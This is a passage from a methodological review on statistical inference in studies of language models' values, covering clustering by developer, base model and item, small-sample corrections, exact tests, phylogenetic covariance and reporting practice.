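*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a conversation full of "no" verdicts makes a model more likely to say no to the next item. Twelve models from five providers judged 63 items, such as whether a piece of code is ready for release. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. On average, the earlier verdicts raised the probability of "no" by about five percentage points.

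Each of the 8,387 observations is the shift for one language model on one item under one kind of history. A mixed-effects model with crossed random effects attributed 2.6% of the variance to language models and 6.6% to items, and the rest was residual. Temkit concludes that an individual score depends more on the choice of items than on the choice of language model. Applying the design effect to the items gives an effective sample size of about 870.

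Both statements are correct, but they don't apply to a claim about language models in general. As fractions of the total variance, the models contribute 0.026/12, or 0.0022, to the variance of the average shift, the items contribute 0.066/63, or 0.0010, and the residual contributes 0.0001. The model component is the largest of the three for the average, although it is the smallest for a single observation. If the twelve models are the only ones of interest, their contribution disappears and the effective sample size is about 865, which matches Temkit's figure. If they are a sample of models, it is about 300, which is probably still too high because the mixed-effects model has no term for providers.

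Besides luck, the residual includes any tendency of particular language models to respond unusually to particular items. This is the M of the invented panel, and Temkit's model has no separate term for it.

Models can account for a much larger share. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models from different providers score 1,946 transcripts of companies' earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and integrity. On average, 34.4% of the variance was between transcripts and 33.4% was between providers. The remaining 32.2% combined differences between providers that varied from transcript to transcript with any random noise.

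The two studies differ partly because Temkit subtracted the answers each model gave in a fresh conversation. This removes any steady tendency to say no, so the 2.6% reflects only how much models differ in their susceptibility to conversation history. A small share for models in a study of changes therefore doesn't show how much their overall levels differ.

If one provider's model scores every transcript 0.2 higher, the transcripts' average scores rise but their ranking doesn't change. The provider component therefore counts as error when estimating the transcripts' absolute level, but not when ranking them. With the average shares above, the reliability of a seven-model average is 0.344/(0.344 + 0.322/7), or 0.88, for ranking and 0.79 for absolute level. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that ten of the 13 measures reached 0.80 for ranking but only five did for level. In a study of the models'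 own values, the provider component would be part of what the study is trying to measure.

Because there was only one model per provider, nobody can tell whether the 33.4% comes from the provider or from the particular model. Separating the two effects would take at least two models from each of several providers.

### Simpler alternatives

Researchers can handle clustering without specifying every term.

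| Method | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Computes one score per cluster and runs an ordinary test on the scores | Hides variation within clusters |
| Generalised estimating equations (GEE) | Fit the average response using an assumed correlation within clusters, and estimate the error from the spread between clusters | Need many clusters |
| Cluster-robust standard errors | Fit an ordinary regression, then recalculate its standard errors from each cluster's combined residuals | Need many clusters |
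| Cluster bootstrap | Redraws whole clusters at random and repeats the analysis | Can't create clusters that the sample lacks |

Averaging gives the same answer as a mixed model if the clusters are the same size and the predictor is constant within each one. In the invented panel, a t-test on six developer averages gives the same estimate and standard error for the gap between countries as the full model does, provided no estimated variance is zero. Lin cites McNabb and Murayama for this equivalence and argues that researchers shouldn't dismiss averaging just because more complex methods exist.

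The results differ when the clusters differ in size. Suppose one developer supplies four models and another supplies one. Averaging within each developer weights the two developers equally, while counting each model separately weights them 4 to 1. A mixed model weights each developer by its precision, so the variances above give weights of 1/0.0046 to 1/0.0061, or about 1.3 to 1. Averaging is much closer to the mixed model here, and it will usually be close when most of the variance lies between developers.

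GEE and a logistic mixed model can give different coefficients for the same data even when both are right. GEE estimates the change in the average response, which was 0.69 in the example above, while the mixed model estimates the change for a given item, which was 1. GEE is the more direct choice for a claim about average value scores.

Mixed models also make stronger assumptions about correlations than clustered standard errors do. A random intercept for each reading passage implies that any two questions about the same passage are equally correlated, whichever passage it is. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors sums the products of the residuals within each passage. Mandujano Reyes shows that the two methods give the same standard errors if the mixed model's assumption holds, and suggests comparing them as a check. If they differ, some clusters are probably more tightly correlated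 than others.

The basic versions of GEE and cluster-robust standard errors allow for only one set of clusters. Generalizing to both developers and items requires a version that handles two sets, or a mixed model. Lin warns that conventional cluster-robust standard errors can be too small with fewer than about 20 clusters, though corrections exist, and recommends the bootstrap as a sensitivity check. For questions that share a passage, Lin cites simulations by Jackson in which corrected standard errors were more accurate than bootstrapped ones.

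### When the base model is a confounder

A random intercept for base models assumes that the effect of each base is unrelated to the predictor. This is often false for released models because people don't choose bases at random.

Suppose fine-tunes of base P score 0.7 on average and fine-tunes of base Q score 0.5, and a new fine-tuning method has no effect on either. If eight of P's ten fine-tunes use the new method but only two of Q's ten do, the fine-tunes that use it average 0.66 and the others average 0.54. The gap of 0.12 comes entirely from the bases. A random intercept for base removes only part of the gap, because the estimate combines comparisons within bases with comparisons between them. If base is a fixed effect instead, the estimate uses only comparisons within each base and is correctly zero.

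Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) did something similar with tests of ability in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They treat the base model as a common cause of all of a model's abilities, and fine-tuning as an intervention on those abilities. The leaderboard lists a "base model" for many entries, but that model is usually a fine-tune itself, so they used other information to identify the original base for 3,360 models.

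Jin and colleagues then analysed the descendants of each base model separately. For five of the eight most common bases, the descendants' scores varied across the six benchmarks in roughly the same pattern. The descendants of the other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, followed different patterns. When the researchers hid some of the scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, they could estimate the missing scores more accurately from that base's descendants alone than from the whole leaderboard.

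A random or fixed intercept can't capture this, because it only shifts all of a base model's descendants up or down together. If value items behave the same way, two items that measure one trait among Llama fine-tunes might measure different traits among Mistral fine-tunes, and a single value score would then mean different things for the two groups. Jin and colleagues' evidence is about ability, so this would need to be tested with value items.

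Controlling for the base can also be a mistake. If a developer's country affects its models' values through the pretraining data the developer chooses, the base is part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A fixed effect for each base would remove that part, along with every other difference between the countries. Controlling for the base is appropriate for claims about what happens after pretraining.

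### A covariance matrix built from ancestry

Nested terms allow only a few degrees of relatedness. In the invented panel, the value scores of two fine-tunes correlate at 0.85 if they share a base, 0.59 if they share only a developer, and 0 otherwise. Real models have more degrees of relatedness, depending on when their lineages split.

Biologists have the same problem with species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that related species aren't independent data points, and proposed a solution based on their family tree. His method assumes that a trait drifts at random along each branch. Two species share all the drift that happened before their lineages split, so the covariance between their values of the trait is proportional to the length of their shared history.

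*Generating the Unheard* (2026), which uses family trees to reconstruct ancestral sounds, sets out the standard formula. If depth is the distance from the root of the tree, the covariance between i and j is

C(i, j) = λ × depth of their most recent common ancestor

and the variance of each is its own depth. λ, named after the biologist Mark Pagel, measures how closely the trait follows the tree. If λ is 1, the covariances are as large as the tree implies, and if it is 0, the species are independent.

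Suppose models J and K separated after 80% of their training, model L separated from both after 50%, and model N has a different base. With λ at 1, the matrix is

| | J | K | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| K | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generalised least squares is a form of regression that weights the data using such a matrix. To estimate the average value score, it gives J and K weights of 16% each, L 26% and N 42%. The four models provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones, or 2.9 if λ is 0.5. As *Multivariate Aspects of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* (2024) explains, ordinary least squares remains unbiased when observations are dependent. The plain average of the four scores is therefore unbiased, but it is less precise than the weighted average, and the usual formula for its standard error is wrong.

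Linguists have turned to these methods for a similar reason. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that models with one effect per language family ignore the structure inside each family. It also notes that linguists build many of their trees from words with a common origin, which exist only within a family, so the trees can't link one family to another. A tree of language models based on inherited weights has a similar gap, since it leaves out shared training data.

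No published analysis seems to use this method to test a claim about language models' values. The closest work, *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025), predicts ability. It recorded which of 2,934 models came from which others through fine-tuning or merging. Its method represents each model as a list of numbers and penalizes the squared distance between the lists of directly linked models. This pulls related models together, much as a covariance matrix would. The method improved the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored lineage.

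That is good evidence that ancestry carries information about ability, but Tamura and colleagues used ancestry to improve predictions, not to calculate standard errors. Yax and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from the distances between models. Because scores within a family can be highly correlated, they took the simpler precaution of testing their predictions on one whole family at a time, after training on all the others.

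A phylogenetic regression on value scores requires a measure of depth. Release dates are a poor measure, since Wu and colleagues found that different families of models change at different speeds. The number of training steps is little better, because a short period of fine-tuning can change a model's stances more than a long period afterwards. Distances between models' answers avoid this problem, but those answers should come from different prompts than the ones used for the value scores. Otherwise the same answers would supply both the scores and the correlations used to judge them.

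Merged models are another difficulty because they have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes of one parent have more similar published attributes than random pairs of models do, and that similarity falls with distance in the family tree, but they note that the graph is no longer a tree once it includes merges. The covariance matrix can still include merged models. Animal breeders have long calculated covariances for offspring with two parents, and a model merged equally from two others could likewise be assigned the average of its parents' covariances with every other model. This assumes that merging two models' weights also averages their values, which nobody has shown.

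### How these models fail

Sometimes the software estimates that a variance is exactly zero, which lme4 reports as a singular fit. In an early version of a simulation that Mandujano Reyes ran with weakly clustered right-or-wrong answers, both random effects had an estimated variance of zero, so the mixed model silently became an ordinary regression that didn't account for clustering. Mandujano Reyes switched to calculating Miller's clustered standard errors directly. In the final simulations, these were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times larger than the naive ones, depending on the strength of the clustering and the size of the clusters.

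A variance estimate of zero is weak evidence that the true variance is zero. In the invented panel, the software in effect compares the spread between developers with the spread expected from their bases and fine-tunes alone, and it estimates zero if the observed spread is smaller. With three developers per country, this happens by chance in about 8% of panels, even though the true standard deviation between developers is 0.06. If the true standard deviation were 0.03, it would happen in about 28%. When the estimate is zero, the software treats bases from the same developer as independent. A researcher who sees a singular fit should report it and compare the result with an analysis that uses one average per developer.

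Leaving a level out has a similar effect, because its variance moves to another term. If the formula has no developer term, most of the differences between developers look like differences between base models, and the standard error falls to about 0.043, as it did when base models were the unit of analysis. The same can happen with a level that nobody recorded, such as a fine-tuning dataset that several developers used.

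A mixed model can't precisely estimate how much groups vary from only a handful of groups, even if its formula includes every level. The six developers' averages in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.058. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among all such developers runs from 0.036 to 0.142. A mixed model typically treats a single estimate from this range as the true value unless the researcher requests a small-sample adjustment. Lin suggests using about 20 or more models for stable variance estimates, but a claim about developers requires a large number of developers.

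## What can be concluded from a handful of developers?

The invented panel has six developers, and many real panels have fewer. Most methods for clustered data rely on theory that holds when there are many clusters. With only six, these methods tend to produce standard errors that are too small, and some tests can't reach significance whatever the data.

### Why clustered standard errors come out too small

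A clustered standard error uses residuals, the differences between the data and the regression's fitted values, to estimate how much developers vary. Because the regression is fitted to those same data, the residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors. This hardly matters with hundreds of clusters. But with three developers per country, each developer makes up a third of the average it is compared with, and the basic formula underestimates the variance of the gap between countries by a third.

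Most software multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. For six developers the factor is 1.2, which still leaves the variance 20% too low. The usual cutoff of 1.96 is also a problem, because it is right only if the standard error is known precisely, and an estimate from six developers is very noisy.

This table shows how often a test at the 5% level would find a difference between two countries that don't differ. The rates are for three developers per country with equal numbers of models, and developer averages that follow a normal distribution with the same variance in both countries.

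| Variance estimate | Cutoff | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 1.96 | 18% |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 1.96 | 15% |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 2.57 (5 degrees of freedom) | 8% |
| Unbiased | 2.78 (4 degrees of freedom) | 5% |

The third row is roughly what the statistics package Stata does by default.

Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about 50 clusters, and warn that panels of 11 to 20 models can have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%. But *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a practical guide for economists, says there is no "magic number". The standard method is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and fails with 200 in unfavourable ones. One of the worst cases is a sample in which a single cluster holds half of the data, which could easily happen if half of the models in a panel were fine-tunes of Qwen. In simulations of this case with 201 clusters, the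 false-positive rate approached 50%.

The standard method also fails badly when only one cluster has the trait being studied. Suppose a researcher asks whether publishing a written constitution affects models' values, and only one developer in the panel has published one. The regression fits that developer's average exactly, so the developer's residuals sum to zero and it appears to add no uncertainty. According to the guide, the standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more.

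### Two corrections

*Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) explains and extends a correction called CR2. The analyst first specifies a working model of the errors, for example that they are independent and have equal variance. CR2 then enlarges each cluster's residuals just enough to make the variance estimate unbiased if the working model is true. Clusters that pull the fitted values further towards themselves get a larger adjustment. In simulations that Pustejovsky and Tipton review, CR2 did better than the alternatives in small samples, even when the working model was wrong.

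CR2 is usually used with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which determine the cutoff based on how noisy the variance estimate is. When three developers are compared with three others, there are 4 degrees of freedom, and the procedure gives the same answer as a t-test on the six developer averages. CR2 is more useful when the design is unbalanced or the regression includes other variables.

The degrees of freedom also fall as a comparison becomes more lopsided. They fall to 2.1 for two developers against four, and to 1.2 for two against 20, because almost all of the uncertainty then comes from the two developers, and the difference between them is the only evidence of how much they vary. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, similarly found that tests were less reliable in simulations with only two treated clusters, and that adding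 untreated clusters made little difference. Their correction sometimes produced a negative variance estimate there.

The other common correction is the wild cluster bootstrap. For a gap between two countries, it works like this:

1. Divide the observed gap by its clustered standard error to get a t-statistic.
2. Refit the regression with the gap fixed at zero, and save the residuals.
3. Toss a coin for each developer. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all that developer's residuals. Flipping them together keeps the developer's models correlated.
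4. Add the residuals to the fitted values from step 2, and calculate the t-statistic for this artificial dataset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are further from zero than the real one.

Six coin flips, one per developer, have only 64 possible outcomes. Reversing all six gives a t-statistic of the same size, so there are at most 32 different sizes, and the p-value can only change in steps of about 0.03. Drawing each developer's multiplier from six values instead of two raises the number of combinations to 46,656. This makes the p-value less coarse, but the data still come from only six developers.

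*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends using this bootstrap almost always, at least as a check. In one set of Pesaran and Xie's simulations, with 50 clusters of very unequal sizes, the standard test's false-positive rate reached 10.9%, while a version of the bootstrap stayed between 4.7% and 5.4%. No method did best in every simulation.

There is less reason to trust the bootstrap with six developers. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review, identifies only one theoretical analysis of the bootstrap with a small, fixed number of clusters, which requires the explanatory variables to have similar distributions in every cluster. A developer's country clearly violates this requirement because it is constant within each developer and differs between developers. When very few clusters are treated, the bootstrap usually errs by almost never finding an effect.

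Lin recommends both corrections as sensitivity analyses when there are fewer than about 20 clusters, and adds that no single cutoff separates safe from unsafe inference. Lin also advises treating comparisons of very few models as descriptions. This advice applies below about five independent models, where every clustered method becomes highly unreliable. Five fine-tunes of one base model wouldn't meet that threshold because they aren't independent.

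### The smallest p-value a panel can produce

An exact test doesn't need a standard error. Suppose country makes no difference, and any three of the six developers were equally likely to be the ones in the first country. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. The most extreme result is that all three developers in one country score higher than all three in the other. This happens in 2 of the 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

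A sign test of whether developers' models favour A counts how many developers' averages fall on each side of 0.5. If both sides are equally likely, the averages for six developers all fall on the same side with probability 2/64.

| Comparison | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 developers against 4 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 against 4 | 35 | 0.057 |
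| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 developers, all on one side | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 developers, all on one side | 64 | 0.031 |

More models, items or answers can't lower any of these limits.

A t-test can give a lower p-value than the exact test. If one country's developers averaged 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 and the other's averaged 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.00002, compared with 0.10 for the exact test. Nearly all of that difference comes from assuming that developers' averages follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with six numbers. The gap between the countries is still striking, and a researcher should report it, but shouldn't take the p-value of 0.00002 literally.

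*Cluster-Robust Inference* points out that exact tests aren't exact if the treatment wasn't randomly assigned or if the treated clusters differ systematically from the others. Developers aren't randomly assigned to countries. If one country's developers are also newer and smaller, a low p-value can't show that the difference in values is due to country.

Even when a significant result is possible, a small panel will usually miss a real difference. With the panel's variances, a true gap of 0.10 between the two countries would be significant in about 28% of studies with three developers on each side. Reaching 80% would take about nine developers per country.

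### Where to spend the budget

Suppose the researcher wants to estimate the average value score on the panel's 100 items over a population of developers. Leaving out the noise from sampling answers, which is tiny, the standard error is

√(0.0036/6 + 0.0016/12 + 0.0009/24) ≈ 0.028

The three terms are for developers, bases and fine-tunes. The table shows what happens if the researcher changes one part of the design.

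| Design | Models | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 24 | 24,000 | 0.028 |
| One answer per item instead of ten | 24 | 2,400 | 0.029 |
| Twice as many answers per item | 24 | 48,000 | 0.028 |
| Twice as many fine-tunes of each base | 48 | 48,000 | 0.027 |
| Twice as many bases per developer | 48 | 48,000 | 0.026 |
| Twice as many developers | 48 | 48,000 | 0.020 |
| Twelve developers with one model each | 12 | 12,000 | 0.023 |

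The last row has half as many models as the original panel but gives a more precise estimate. Adding more models from the original six developers could never match that precision, because the developer term alone would keep the standard error above 0.024.

Adding a developer may cost more than adding a model, since the researcher may need a new account, new code and sometimes a translator. If a new developer costs c times as much to set up as a model costs to test, the best number of models per developer is

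√(c × variance within developers / variance between developers)

With one fine-tune per base, the variance within developers is 0.0016 + 0.0009 = 0.0025. If c is 4, the formula gives 1.7 models per developer, so the researcher should test one or two from each and spend the rest of the budget on more developers. A comparison of fine-tuning methods within each base needs a different allocation, because differences between developers' average scores cancel out.

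Adding items can help almost as much as adding developers. If the claim covers new items as well as new developers, the standard error of the original panel is 0.039. Doubling the developers lowers it to 0.033, and doubling the items lowers it to 0.034. Writing another 100 items is probably much easier than finding six more developers.

Anand found that more of one part of a study's design can't always make up for too little of another. In a study of language models as judges, two judges with 30 items from MT-Bench reached a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge with 77 items. No number of items was enough to reach 0.80 with one judge.

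### Narrowing the claim

The easiest solution is to limit the claim to named models. Items are then the sample, as Miller assumes throughout. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, tests only the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, at four model sizes. It samples 300 configurations of language, prompt wording and other settings for each combination of model, compression level and assigned political stance. The results describe these two families in detail but provide no evidence about how a third would behave.

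Claims about named models go out of date because developers replace their models often. A precise result about one version is weak evidence about the next unless someone has measured how much successive versions differ.

A comparison within families can support a somewhat broader claim, but it can't address country of origin. It also needs more than one model from each family, because models in the same family can behave quite differently. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT models generally leaned libertarian-left in English, while GPT-3.5 leaned more towards the authoritarian right in Urdu. A sign test needs at least six families to support a claim about families in general, even if the effect has the same direction in every family tested.

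### Dropping one family at a time

Another check is to repeat the analysis with each developer left out in turn, which shows whether the result depends on any one of them. In the earlier example, the six developers' averages were 0.66, 0.62, 0.60, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50, and the 95% interval for the population average ran from 0.52 to 0.64. Dropping one developer moves the average only between 0.56 and 0.60, but the interval includes 0.5 if the developer at 0.62 or the one at 0.60 is dropped. If the highest developer is dropped, the interval stays above 0.5 because the spread also shrinks. The estimate is therefore fairly stable, but whether it differs significantly from 0.5 can depend on a single developer.

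An interval can also widen because fewer developers remain, so the change in the estimate is usually more informative than the loss of significance. In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), which studies how certain attention patterns develop inside language models, the estimate for one outcome stayed positive whichever model was left out, while the interval for another included zero only when GLM-4 was left out. The study reasonably concludes that no single model drives the pooled effect, but that this doesn't mean every model shows a strong effect. If a panel contains several related models, though, it is better to drop the whole family, because when only one is dropped, the others can hide its influence.

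*M-GATE* (2026) checked a benchmark's items for bias in a similar way. The grammar items had been selected partly for tricking a panel of five models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. For each developer's models, the researchers recalculated scores using only items that had tricked at least two of the other four panel models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the scores of Meta's models rose by 0.12, and those of DeepSeek's and xAI's models by 0.07. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the panel models themselves, so the original items had also put other models from the same developers at a disadvantage.

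Value tests can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote GYROval's scenarios, and two Gemini models are among the twenty that answered them. Rewriting some of the items with another developer's model would show whether this overlap affects the results.

None of these checks increases the sample size. They also can't detect an influence that all the families share, since dropping any one family leaves that influence in the rest.

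### Adding outside information

A Bayesian analysis can combine six developers' scores with a prior, which is a distribution describing what the researcher believed about the variation between developers before seeing the data. The prior helps avoid absurd estimates, such as a variance of exactly zero, but six developers provide too little evidence to outweigh a strong prior.

The six averages have a standard deviation of 0.058, but the true value could plausibly be 0.04 or 0.10. If the researcher were certain it was 0.04, the 95% interval for the population average would be 0.55 to 0.61. With 0.10, it would be 0.50 to 0.66. A realistic prior would cover a range of values, but the interval would still depend on where the prior put most of its weight. The best source for a prior is probably earlier results from the same test on other developers' models. Without them, the researcher should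 show the interval under at least two reasonable priors.

### Training models for the experiment

Researchers can get more independent units by training models themselves, as Itzhak and colleagues did when they swapped fine-tuning data between two base models. If the researcher makes two copies of each base and randomly chooses which one gets the new method, that random choice justifies an exact test. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031 with six bases and 0.0005 with twelve.

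The main drawback is cost, which usually limits researchers to small models and short training runs. A method that shifts values in a model with 7 billion parameters may have a weaker or different effect on a commercial model that has gone through several more stages of training. Researchers also can't assign some traits, such as the country where a company is based, although they can choose which country's text to train on.

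### Would strict counting leave most questions unanswered?

Some researchers may object that strict counting would rule out most research on models' values, because only a few dozen organisations train large models from scratch.

Many practical questions can still be answered with only a handful of developers because they are about particular models, such as whether an assistant gives different advice in Hindi than in English, or whether an update changed its answers about family duties. More items would help answer these questions, but more developers wouldn't.

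Some general claims also hold when each company counts only once. In Haslett and colleagues' study, the models from all 11 companies answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and this consistency made up for the small number of companies.

A non-significant result can be informative too. If the gap between the panel's two countries were 0.02, the 95% interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.17. That would make a gap of 0.3 implausible, though it wouldn't show that the countries are the same. Reporting only that the difference was "not significant" would leave out this information.

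The objection is right about small effects of factors that vary only between developers, such as country. If two countries' models differ by 0.03, there may never be enough comparable developers to detect that difference reliably. Repeating the study doesn't necessarily help, because ten studies of the same six developers cover only six developers. A researcher can still describe how the two countries' current models differ, but whether country caused the difference may remain unknown, and counting 24,000 answers as independent wouldn't change that.

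### What a paper should report

A paper should report the number of units at every level: developers, base models, models, items, and answers per item. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes the number of clusters as even more important to report than the number of observations, and also recommends reporting the median and maximum cluster size. Cluster sizes matter when a panel is uneven. For example, if one developer supplied 14 of 24 models, the other five supplied two each, and models from the same developer always agreed, the plain average over models would be only as precise as the average of 2.7 independent developers.

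Items need the same treatment if several share a scenario or passage. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. On one reading test, accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error.

A paper should also list each model's developer, exact version and base, along with any known teacher models or shared fine-tuning data, and state which of these are unknown. Guessing ancestry from the outputs is a poor substitute. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) matched models by the probabilities of their single-token answers and assigned 59.5% of 163 models to their documented family, compared with 18.4% by chance. This is accurate enough to flag two models that may be related, but a table of ancestry built this way would contain many errors.

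Lin asks researchers to report intraclass correlations along with the number of clusters. For a panel of models, this means one correlation for answers to the same item, one for fine-tunes of the same base and one for models from the same developer. The last two will often be very uncertain, so they need uncertainty intervals, but they are still worth publishing because other researchers need them to plan studies.

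Finally, the researcher should choose the unit of analysis before collecting the data and record the choice in a preregistration, as Lin recommends. A researcher who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a significant one among tests that range from 4 to 23,998 degrees of freedom. For the invented panel, the record could be one sentence: "We will compare the two countries using one average per developer, three against three, and will treat any analysis of individual models as exploratory."
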